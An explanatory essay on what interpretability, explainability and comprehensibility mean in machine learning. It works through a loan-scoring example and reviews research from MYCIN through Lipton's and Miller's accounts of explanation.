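# Interpretability, Explainability and Comprehensibility in Machine Learning

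## What does it mean to ask that a machine-learning system be understandable?

In machine learning, a programmer supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them, and the procedure works out the rest of the program. Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use such programs to help make decisions about people, and as the programs have grown more complicated, more people have asked to understand them. They variously ask that an AI system be interpretable, explainable or comprehensible. Research on the problem is usually called explainable AI, or XAI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to a project of DARPA, the American military's research agency. Authors have offered rival definitions of all three words, but the definitions make little sense without some idea of what there is to understand in such a program and what makes it hard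 to understand.

### A loan decision in four numbers

A machine-learning system is built around a model, which is a function that turns an input into an output. The input is a case described in numbers, and the output is a number or a category. The model's parameters are the numbers inside the function that determine how much each part of the input counts. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match a set of past cases as closely as possible.

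Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and fits a logistic regression to its records. Logistic regression is among the simplest models for yes-or-no questions. It multiplies each input by a parameter, called a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. The bank's model takes three inputs and has four parameters:

z = −2 + 0.05 × income (in thousands) − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in job

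To turn the score z into a probability p, the model applies the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This function converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, and a score of 0 becomes 0.5, as Christoph Molnar explains in *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning. The bank approves a loan when z is at least 0, meaning that the estimated probability of repayment is at least one half.

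An applicant earns 40 thousand, has missed two payments and has spent four years in the same job. The score z is −2 + 2 − 1.6 + 0.4 = −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23, and the bank refuses the loan. With no missed payments, z would have been 0.4 and the probability about 0.60, and the bank would have approved it. Any of three other changes would also have been enough, because each brings z to exactly 0: an income of 64 thousand, sixteen years in the job, or an income of 48 thousand with one missed payment instead of two. Each of these changes gives a correct explanation of the refusal, and the formula provides no basis for choosing one as *the* explanation.

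Knowing the formula by heart may not be enough to answer an applicant's questions. Martens and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it, which may combine several models and add business rules such as blacklists. If the bank rejects everyone who has ever gone bankrupt, that rule will not appear in the model's four parameters. They also point out that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy", and that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing them. The weight on years in the job describes how the score responds to that number, but it may be positive only because people in steady jobs tend to have savings, which the model never receives as an input. In that case, staying in a job raises an applicant's score without making them more likely to repay.

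### Seeing inside a neural network

The bank could replace the formula with a large neural network that does the same job. A neural network also multiplies and adds, but it does so repeatedly, in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its own weights, sums them, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the results on. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar writes in *Methods Overview*, another chapter of the textbook, that a human has no chance of following the exact path from data to prediction. No single weight has the role that −0.8 had in the formula, because the number of missed payments enters many sums and its effect in each depends on the other inputs.

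The bank's engineers can see all of this. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start from the same situation in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*. The code that defines an image-recognition network and its training fits into fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to understand it. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers have access to every weight and every elementary operation, yet nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

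In their view, compactness is missing. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, and any short list people write leaves out rules that matter a good deal. Recognising everyday objects is more like Go, they argue, because it requires knowing many particular facts about the world. For example, balloons come in rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle.

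The argument assumes that understanding requires a short description, a premise Lillicrap and Kording hold only provisionally. They allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their argument is also stronger for some tasks than for others. If repayment depends on a handful of factors in a regular way, a short description of the loan network may well exist, even if no one has found it, while there may be none for a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object.

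People often call such a network a black box, which is software engineers' term for any system whose workings are hidden. Preece (2018) notes in *Asking 'Why' in AI* that they call a transparent system a glass box. In the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) objects to a speaker's slide at a university event that called AIs black boxes that no one fully understands. Henry argues that the label combines two separate claims, that we cannot look inside and that we have not finished understanding what we see. The refused applicant cannot look inside, and neither can anyone who reaches a commercial model only through its maker's interface. The bank's engineers can. Henry compares their position with that of biologists, who have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

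Publishing the network's weights would therefore do little for the applicant. Preece doubts that the weights of a multi-layer network would inform anyone. Researchers have tools for analysing them, but a tool can return an answer without having found anything. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis picked out regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of statistical tests. According to Méloux and colleagues, several influential methods for explaining networks can likewise give plausible-looking results for networks with random weights, which have not yet learned anything to explain.

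### Whole models and single decisions

A request to understand the bank's network may concern the whole model or one of its decisions. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across applicants, while a local explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal above. Anyone with a global explanation of the four-parameter formula can work out every local one. This may not be possible for the network, because global methods usually describe averages. If the network penalised missed payments heavily for people new to their jobs and ignored them for everyone else, the average effect would be wrong for both groups. An analyst may also establish that this applicant would have passed with no missed payments, but learn nothing from that about the next applicant.

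Some requests fall in between. Molnar gives the example of a regression with hundreds of inputs. Nobody grasps the whole model at once, but a reader can still interpret its weights one at a time.

A local explanation also has to do more than repeat the output. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, imagine a bank telling a refused applicant that the algorithm outputted a "no". They argue that this may be a reason for the refusal but gives no insight into how the refusal came about, and they compare it to a parent's "because I said so".

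### Built to be understood, or explained afterwards

Instead of the network, the bank could have used a model that people can follow. Molnar calls this interpretability by design, and many authors call such models intrinsically interpretable. The training procedure searches only among models of a suitable kind, such as short decision trees or weighted sums with few terms. The alternative is a post hoc explanation, obtained after training from a separate method or from the model itself.

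Many post hoc methods do not examine the network's weights. To find out how much the network relies on missed payments, an analyst can shuffle that column of the data, so that each applicant has somebody else's record, and measure how much worse the predictions become. Another common method, LIME, fits a small, simple model to the network's behaviour on inputs similar to one applicant's and uses that model as the explanation. Molnar is wary of using such methods to justify high-stakes decisions because they add a second model on top of the one being explained. Martens and colleagues find it ironic that researchers respond to a model's complexity by adding another complex layer.

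Intrinsic models can also be hard to interpret. In the loan formula, a change in an input has a constant effect on z, but its effect on the probability of repayment varies. One fewer missed payment always adds 0.8 to z, which multiplies the odds of repayment (the probability of repayment divided by the probability of default) by e^0.8, or about 2.2. This raises the refused applicant's probability of repayment from 0.23 to 0.40, but for someone with the same record and an income of 120, it raises the probability only from 0.94 to 0.97. A reader who thinks in probabilities has to do further work on the weights after training, so Molnar questions whether logistic regression is wholly intrinsic.

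In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan Chase, could predict how small models behave, and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw the parameters of models with two inputs, an example input with its output, and a change to one of the inputs. They had to say which way the output would move, and by roughly how much. Many worked out the direction, which follows from the sign of the weight. When they had to give the size of the change for a logistic regression, they most often answered "don't know", less often gave a wrong answer, and rarely gave the right one. For straight-line approximations of the same models, most answers were right.

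The researchers did not tell participants what kind of model they were looking at, which made the task harder than it would have been with the formula. But sharing the weights is a common way of being open about a model, and here professionals who had the weights could not judge how much a small change would affect the result.

### An older demand

The demand for explainable programs is older than deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules drawn from specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging command, RULE, which Edward Shortliffe added to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that physicians could use an English version.

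*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the project's 1984 history, credits much of the later interest in explanation to a 1973 essay by Gorry, of MIT, who argued that a medical program must explain its actions in terms a physician can understand. Randall Davis then replaced the RULE command with WHY. When MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", a physician could type WHY to learn that the answer would help determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. A second WHY led to the question of steroids, and a third to the organisms that might be causing the patient's meningitis.

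The builders wanted explanations for several reasons. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain what it did. In a later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for such a program. The 1984 chapter lists the reasons as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These overlap, but a programmer looking for a faulty rule needs an accurate explanation, while an inaccurate one might persuade a physician just as well.

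Education was the hardest test of MYCIN's rules. William Clancey built GUIDON to tutor medical students from them and found them poorly suited to teaching. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but MYCIN's rules contained neither fact. A student who kept typing WHY would get more rules and goals, but never the reason a rule was right. MYCIN also tried its rules in numerical order, which reflected only the order in which people had entered them, so the program could not give a student a medical reason for considering one hypothesis before another.

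More detail alone would not have solved this problem. Clancey observes that an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonding, while most readers are satisfied once they learn about the drug's effect on teeth. Where to stop depends on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows. In a later retrospective, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that as a newcomer to the project he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct. By 1993 he had come to think of a "glass box" as a relation between a program's design and the practices of a community, so the same program might be transparent to a specialist in infections and opaque to a student.

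People could inspect MYCIN's rules, and a physician could follow a chain of them to its goal, but a student could still fail to see why any of them held. Do "interpretable", "explainable" and "comprehensible" refer to different kinds of understanding like these, or to the same property?

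## How do researchers use the words interpretability and explainability?

In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that machine-learning conferences kept publishing papers on "interpretability" although nobody had agreed what it meant. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) tried to examine this complaint using word counts. They searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in four fields: computational linguistics (ACL), neural networks and machine learning (NIPS), computer vision (ICCV and ECCV), and cognitive science (COGSCI). They treated the strings "explain" and "explanation" as signs of explainability, "interpret" as a sign of interpretability, and "compreh" as a sign of comprehensibility. They normalised the counts so that years and conferences could be compared. They then collected the words that appeared unusually often within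 a 20-word window of a match and drew a word cloud for each field.

Cognitive scientists used the words far more than researchers in the other fields. Doran and colleagues suggest this is because cognitive science exists to explain the mind. Use in the NIPS papers rose briefly in 2008 and slightly in 2016. The word "model" appeared near these words in every field, but the other nearby words varied. Cognitive scientists wrote about participants, tasks and effects; computational linguists about features, examples and words; NIPS authors about methods, algorithms and results; and vision researchers about images and objects. Doran and colleagues concluded that authors sometimes want to know how a system works and sometimes how it got from a particular input to its output, and they based their classification of systems on that difference.

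The search matched strings regardless of meaning, so it is weak evidence for much of this. "Compreh" matches "comprehensive" and "reading comprehension", a standard task in computational linguistics. "Explain" matches "as we explain in Section 3", and a psychologist explaining an experimental effect counts the same as an engineer explaining a network. The word clouds also pool the three groups of strings, so they cannot show whether researchers used "interpret" for one purpose and "explain" for another.

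Doran and colleagues also describe their data inconsistently, as paper titles in the abstract and as whole proceedings in the body. The body is probably right, since few titles are long enough to fill a 20-word window. They plot frequencies only for "explain" and "explanation" and state that the other two groups follow a similar pattern, so readers can't tell how often authors chose one word over another.

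*A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (Clinciu and Hastie, 2019) compares definitions of transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. Clinciu and Hastie first selected papers by relevance and keyword, then kept by hand those that defined or compared the terms. They set dictionary entries beside quotations from the literature. Their Venn diagram shows interpretability and explainability as partly overlapping, because a model may be interpretable without providing any explanations. They regard interpreting a model and explaining a system's behaviour as fundamentally different activities, and they warn researchers against using the terms interchangeably.

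Clinciu and Hastie's quotations separate the terms less clearly than their diagram does. All five quotations they list under explainability contain the word "interpretability" or "interpretable", and in one of them the computer scientist Tim Miller equates the two concepts. Clinciu and Hastie also looked only at authors who had defined their terms, and who may well be more careful than the rest. They give no figures for how common each usage is, and recommend an empirical analysis as future work. Comprehensibility is not among their four words, and appears only as "comprehensible" in a dictionary's definition of "intelligible".

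### Counting papers

Several authors have since counted papers by term. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, searched the computer-science section of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. One query matched papers with "interpretability" or "interpretable" in the title, or phrases such as "interpretable machine learning" in the abstract. The other did the same for "explainability" and "explainable", and added "XAI". Leblanc plots the natural logarithm of each year's total and gives no raw numbers. A gap of one unit on the plot means one term has almost three times as many papers as the other.

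Leblanc interprets the trend as a tendency to train black boxes and explain them afterwards while neglecting models that people can follow directly. He adds that authors often write "interpretability" where he would write "explainability", but not the reverse. If he is right, some of the papers he counts under interpretability are about explaining black boxes, so there is less work on interpretable models, in his sense, than the count suggests. This supports his argument, but it also means that the plot measures which words authors use and is weak evidence of what their papers are about.

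Publication counts for the two terms depend heavily on the search phrase. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, found 1,963 publications for 2024 in the Web of Science database under "explainable artificial intelligence" and only 64 under "interpretable artificial intelligence", a ratio of about 31 to 1. But "interpretable machine learning" returned 960 for the same year, which reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1. Authors seem to pair "explainable" with "artificial intelligence" and "interpretable" with "machine learning", so the count for any one phrase partly reflects these pairings.

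In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) searched another database, Scopus, for papers that contained "machine learning" and a second term. For 2025 they report 8,097 papers with "interpretable" and 7,767 with "interpretability", and call these the fastest-growing combinations. They also write that explainable machine learning has outnumbered interpretable machine learning since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the first statement, and they give no figure for "explainable".

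Keyword searches also miss papers. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 papers, of which a keyword search found 3,101. Jacovi found the rest by using curated reading lists and following citations. The search required a paper to match at least two keywords from a list that included terms for both interpretability and explainability, but not "comprehensibility".

### Asking people

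For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study software that processes human language, and asked them to define "interpretability" and "explainability" and distinguish between them. Seven considered the words interchangeable. Ten tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its internals. Ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output, in one interviewee's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process".

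These groups overlap. Only eight people rejected the idea that the words were interchangeable, so at least two of the ten who connected interpretability with a model's internals were among the seven who accepted it. Some people evidently see a difference in emphasis between the words but don't mind which one a colleague uses. The interviewers also asked for a distinction and sent the questions in advance, so they may have drawn out differences that people seldom consider at work.

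The sample is small and partly self-selected. Dhaini and colleagues wrote to 94 experts, 14 of whom expressed interest, and a referral brought the total to 15. They caution against generalising from the percentages. They also report that practitioners used more consistent terminology than academics, but the study included only five academics according to its list of participants, or six according to its discussion of limitations. For the rest of the paper, they use "explainability" for both concepts.

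### Equating, distinguishing, and doing neither

Other authors deliberately treat the two words as synonyms. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, collected 606 papers from twelve computer-science conferences to find out how researchers evaluate explanations. They equate interpretability with explainability so as not to exclude work "because of different terminology". This is sensible for a review because, if Leblanc is right about how authors use the words, a reviewer who searched only for "explainability" would miss many papers on that subject. Nauta and colleagues also give their own definition of "explanation", so readers know what they were collecting.

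Some researchers, less deliberately, draw a distinction and then drop it. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe an interpretable model as one whose structure makes plain how it predicts, and explainability as the ability to describe explicitly the reasons for a decision. They then say they will use the terms "loosely and interchangeably", as is common in the literature. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) also drops the distinction, but for the same reason as Nauta, to cover all the related work.

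In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reserve "interpretable" for models that designers have kept simple enough for people to follow, and "explainability" for post hoc methods. They still searched for both words in their literature survey, because many researchers who analyse networks after training call their field mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers who distinguish between the two words do so in different ways. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka associate explainability with why a system produced its output, and interpretability with how the system works inside. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, instead associates interpretability with "why?" and explainability with "how?". In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers, most of them surveys. They quote three conflicting distinctions and propose a fourth in response.

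The disagreement has continued. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) sorts a selection of the literature, chosen for its variety, into three camps. The first holds that a model with a transparent mechanism can explain its outputs by default. The second holds that an explainable model is always interpretable, but an interpretable one may fail to give a valid explanation. The third uses the words interchangeably. Zhong makes no claim about the size of each camp. He too then gives his own definitions.

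### What the confusion costs

Two papers from the summer of 2026 use "explainability" in different senses, which can cause confusion. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that understanding to existing scientific knowledge. Because the second step depends on the first, they write that in general no model is explainable but not interpretable. A month later, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) presented a system that rates the credibility of web domains. The paper concedes that the system may not be fully interpretable at the level of its parameters, but argues that the system still gives insight into its decisions because its components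 produce justifications and its last stage is a decision tree. It uses "explainability" to mean the ability to give a reason for an output after the fact.

The two groups are measuring different things, so the second paper is not a counterexample to the first, though the shared wording may suggest it is. The credibility system would meet the physicists' standard only if its inner workings matched what specialists know about unreliable websites. The justifications alone cannot show whether they do, and the system's developers state that they did not evaluate the quality of the justifications. Conversely, a physicist may know exactly where and why a fast approximation of a simulator breaks down, even if the approximation never gives a reason for a single output. Classifying both systems as "explainable" would therefore group two unrelated achievements together.

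A stricter division between interpretability and explainability would not prevent every dispute over terms, because researchers also disagree about what "explanation" means. Many language models contain a mechanism called attention, which assigns a weight to each word of the input, and researchers often present these weights as a guide to which words mattered. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights were often uncorrelated with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could yield equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on one's definition of explanation. The dispute was also partly empirical, as Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests, in which the alternative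 weights performed poorly.

This is the best reason not to worry much about the two terms. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they are explaining and to whom, and they offer counterfactual explanations as a model of clarity. A counterfactual explanation identifies a minimal change to the input that would have altered the output. The bank in the earlier example could tell its applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been 64 thousand and everything else had stayed the same. Anyone with the formula can check that statement, whether the bank calls it interpretability or explainability.

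Few papers reach that standard of precision. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers that appeared in 2023 and 2024 at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. According to the model's answers, only 11% of the papers contained a formal definition of their explainability goal. The figure is approximate, since the researchers checked just 25 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. It may also understate how clear the field is because, as the researchers point out, a problem statement can be clear without being formal. When a paper has no clear problem statement, formal or informal, readers have to guess what it means by "interpretability" or "explainability".

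## What do Lipton and Miller mean by interpretability and explanation?

Researchers sometimes call models interpretable without defining the word. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, considered whether they all had the same meaning in mind and concluded from the literature that they did not. In his view, "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, so a claim that one model is more interpretable than another may be true for only some of them.

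Lipton began with why people want interpretability. Researchers usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers, so anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something that this comparison leaves out. A hiring program, for example, should pick productive employees, but it should also be ethical and legal, and programmers usually cannot express ethics as a number for training to maximise. Lipton also described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as safer than others, and in the data they were, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction correct. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this problem, but a doctor who saw how asthma affected the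 model's predictions might have noticed it.

### Transparency at three levels

Lipton sorts the properties that people call interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc interpretation, which concerns what else a person can learn from it. A model can be transparent as a whole, in its parts, or in how its training works.

Lipton calls transparency of the whole model simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The bank's four-parameter formula easily meets this standard. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacities are so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. This is still a wide range, since a week is about 10,000 times as long as a minute.

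Lipton also notes that a model can be very large even when each prediction takes little work. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions needs only 20 answers to classify an applicant, but it can have 2^20 end points, or just over a million. A loan officer could follow any single decision, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind.

Transparency of the parts, or decomposability, requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might be described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails this test, even if it is small. Lipton warns against trusting weights even when they seem to make sense. A model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.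 This is presumably because the people most at risk are also more likely to get vaccinated.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Linear models provably converge to a unique solution in training, even on new data. Deep learning has no such guarantee. The guarantee is useful to a bank that retrains its model every year without human oversight, but it doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

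Lipton uses these levels to dispute the common belief that linear models and decision trees are inherently interpretable and neural networks are not. Consider a small network that takes the bank's three inputs, passes them to two intermediate units and combines those into a score. It has 11 parameters, and a person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. A logistic regression with 5,000 inputs has 5,001 parameters, too many for anyone to work through this way, so the network is more simulatable. The regression may still be more decomposable, because each weight belongs to a named input, while the network's intermediate units need not correspond to anything a banker would recognise. The regression is also more algorithmically transparent. Lipton adds that a linear model often matches a deep network's accuracy only if its designers heavily engineer the inputs, and then it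 loses decomposability too.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) disputes this conclusion. It defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms. By that definition, a deep decision tree or a huge linear model is still interpretable as long as its inputs are, and so is the source code of the Linux operating system, although it might overwhelm a developer. This does not show that Lipton is wrong about size, because the survey has in effect kept something like decomposability as its test and dropped simulatability. Lipton's point was that people choose between such tests without mentioning it.

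### Explaining what nobody can see into

A post hoc interpretation can be useful without revealing how a model works. Lipton describes four common kinds:

- Text. Researchers trained one model to play a game and a second to put its strategy into words, using explanations that human players had given. Lipton points out that the results may not describe the first model's decisions, however plausible they sound.
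- Visualisation. Engineers altered images to excite chosen units of an image-recognition network, and dogs' faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals.
- Local explanation. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed, but moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.
- Example. A program can support its diagnosis of a tumour by showing the doctor other tumours that its model treats as similar.

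Lipton concludes that two popular notions of interpretability contradict each other. One requires transparency, which people lack because their brains are black boxes. The other counts human decision-makers as interpretable because they can explain their actions, as some authors had argued. Lipton replies that such explanations are unlikely to reveal the algorithms by which brains work. By this second standard, an opaque model that gives reasons afterwards might also be interpretable.

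*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work of philosophy, develops the same observation. People have always explained and justified their actions without knowing how their neurons are structured, so explanation does not require knowledge of internal structure. It does not follow that such knowledge is irrelevant, though the book calls that conclusion tempting. If it were irrelevant, researchers who study the computations inside networks would be going about explanation the wrong way. A mechanic can often explain a breakdown without opening the engine, but when two mechanics disagree, opening it may show which is right.

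People's explanations of themselves are also less reliable than this comparison suggests. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments and rely instead on general beliefs about how such decisions are made. Later researchers qualified this by distinguishing reports of information a person attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference, such as why they made a decision. A loan officer may therefore report correctly that they looked at the missed payments but be mistaken that those payments determined the decision.

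Lipton acknowledges that people may decide by one process and explain by another. He cites colleges that attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", explanations that, according to journalists and social scientists, often disguised racial or gender discrimination. He warns that if developers tune explanations to satisfy recipients, they may produce misleading but plausible ones, intentionally or not. This is a problem of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. Lipton does not reject post hoc methods, but he asks anyone who claims interpretability to first define it specifically and then show that the model or explanation meets that definition. A year later, Doran and colleagues published their own definitions, which separate interpretable systems from comprehensible ones.

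### Miller's definition and its origin

Tim Miller uses a single definition of interpretability, "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", and counts any output of an AI system as a decision. He equates interpretability with explainability. His paper *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) reviews what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another, and argues that AI researchers had been relying on their own intuitions instead.

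Miller distinguishes explanation from interpretability and explainability. He treats an explanation as one way for an observer to understand a decision. The other two ways he mentions are designing a system whose decisions are inherently easier to understand and introspection by the observer. He also distinguishes justification, which is an account of why a decision is good and need not describe how it was made.

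Miller attributes his definition of interpretability to Biran and Cotton's 2017 survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. *Explain To Decide* quotes a different sentence from that survey, which calls systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", and says that Miller adapted it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) lists Miller's sentence and Biran and Cotton's as separate definitions. The wording of Miller's definition is therefore probably his own.

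Later papers repeat or change his attribution. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) credits the definition to both papers. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) does the same and puts a slightly altered version in quotation marks. *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) calls it one of the most quoted definitions and credits it to Miller and Lipton, although Lipton argued in 2016 that no single definition would be enough.

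Miller's sense of "interpretability" and Biran and Cotton's can lead to different conclusions about the same system. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, report that Biran and Cotton reserve the word for a model's internal operations, and hold that a system can give justifications without being interpretable. Suppose the bank uses its large neural network, and an analyst shows the applicant that they would have passed if they had missed no payments. The decision is now more interpretable to the applicant in Miller's sense, because they understand a cause of it, but not in Biran and Cotton's, because nobody understands the network's operations any better.

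### What happens when someone explains

"Explanation" can refer to an activity or to its result, and Miller distinguishes two such activities. In the cognitive process, the explainer works out the causes of an event and selects some of them. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to another person, usually in some kind of conversation, until that person knows enough to understand the causes. The explanation itself is the product of the cognitive process, and Miller defines it as an answer to a why-question.

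This rules out some things that AI researchers call explanations. Identifying causes, which Miller calls attribution, is only part of the cognitive process. A program that extracts a chain of causes and displays it has attributed the decision to those causes, but has not necessarily explained it to anyone. An expert may be able to build an explanation from the display, but Miller thinks it is unreasonable to expect lay users to do this for most AI models.

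An explanation can answer questions other than why-questions. Miller sorts explanatory questions by the reasoning they require, following Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation". The table adds a version of each question for the refused applicant, who earns 40 thousand, has missed two payments and has spent four years in the same job.

| Question | Reasoning | What the reasoner does | Loan example |
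|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Infers unobserved events from observed ones | The bank refused this person. Have they probably missed payments? |
| How? | Interventionist | Simulates a change to see whether the event still happens | Would the bank refuse them on an income of 70 thousand? |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulates alternative causes to see whether the event still happens | Would the bank have refused them if they had never missed a payment? |

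Miller considers why-questions the hardest, because the reasoner has to undo something that happened and imagine what would have followed. For the bank's formula, though, the last two questions take the same work. Someone changes a number and calculates z again, and in both cases the bank would approve the loan. The questions take different work once they concern the applicant's life, because a person who had earned more might also have missed fewer payments, and the formula contains no information about that.

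### Why refused rather than approved?

Miller draws four findings from the literature on how people explain things. The first is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one event happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who is not the Lipton of *The Mythos*. The right answer depends on the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving it closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either choice.

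A foil can make explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. To explain why it labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, the program can cite just the six legs. In Miller's table of features, beetles and flies both have six legs and two wings, so the answer to "why a beetle rather than a fly?" has to cite the number of eyes instead.

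The refused applicant would naturally ask, "why was I refused rather than approved?" This foil narrows the answer much less. The applicant's score fell 1.2 short, and a clean payment record, a higher income or a longer time in the job could each have closed the gap. Missed payments, income and time in the job are therefore all answers to the question.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal definition of a cause, which Miller recommends to computer scientists, gives the same result. Informally, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if the facts and the outcome are both real, if the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different in some way, and if the set contains nothing superfluous. The missed payments, the income and the years in the job each meet this definition on their own, but the income and missed payments together do not, because either one alone is enough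 to meet it.

Peter Lipton anticipated this difficulty. As Miller reports, he showed that answering "why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. When the only possible outcomes are refusal and approval, "rather than approved" means no more than "rather than not refused". To narrow the answer, the applicant needs a more specific comparison. Miller takes two from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber:

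- A comparison with another person. A neighbour with two missed payments and four years in the job earns 70 thousand, scores 0.3 and gets the loan. The applicant was refused and the neighbour was not because of income.
- A comparison with another time. A year ago the applicant had the same income, three years in the job and no missed payments, and would have scored 0.3. The extra year in the job has since added 0.1 and the missed payments have taken away 1.6, so the missed payments explain the change.

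Both answers are correct, but they identify different causes of the same refusal. If the bank doesn't know which comparison the applicant has in mind, it may give a true answer that doesn't address the applicant's question. Miller sees this as a practical problem for designers, because people often don't state the foil, and a program will have to ask for it or guess.

His second finding is that people rarely expect a complete list of causes. They select one or two, with predictable biases. The influences he reviews include how abnormal a cause is and whether it involves responsibility or a broken social norm. Most people would therefore probably blame the missed payments rather than the income, although the formula gives no reason to prefer them.

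The third finding is that causes matter more than probabilities. Miller grants that an explanation should be true and likely, but holds that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless it comes with a causal explanation. If the bank told the applicant that the model predicts 77% of people with their record will default, Miller would expect the applicant to ask why. The bank can truthfully say that the missed payments lowered the score, but it may not be able to explain what causes people with missed payments to default, because the model's weights record only correlations in past cases.

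Finally, explanations are social, in that an explainer tailors them to what they think the listener already believes. For example, an applicant who knows about the missed payments but thinks one was too old to count needs to hear about that payment rather than the formula.

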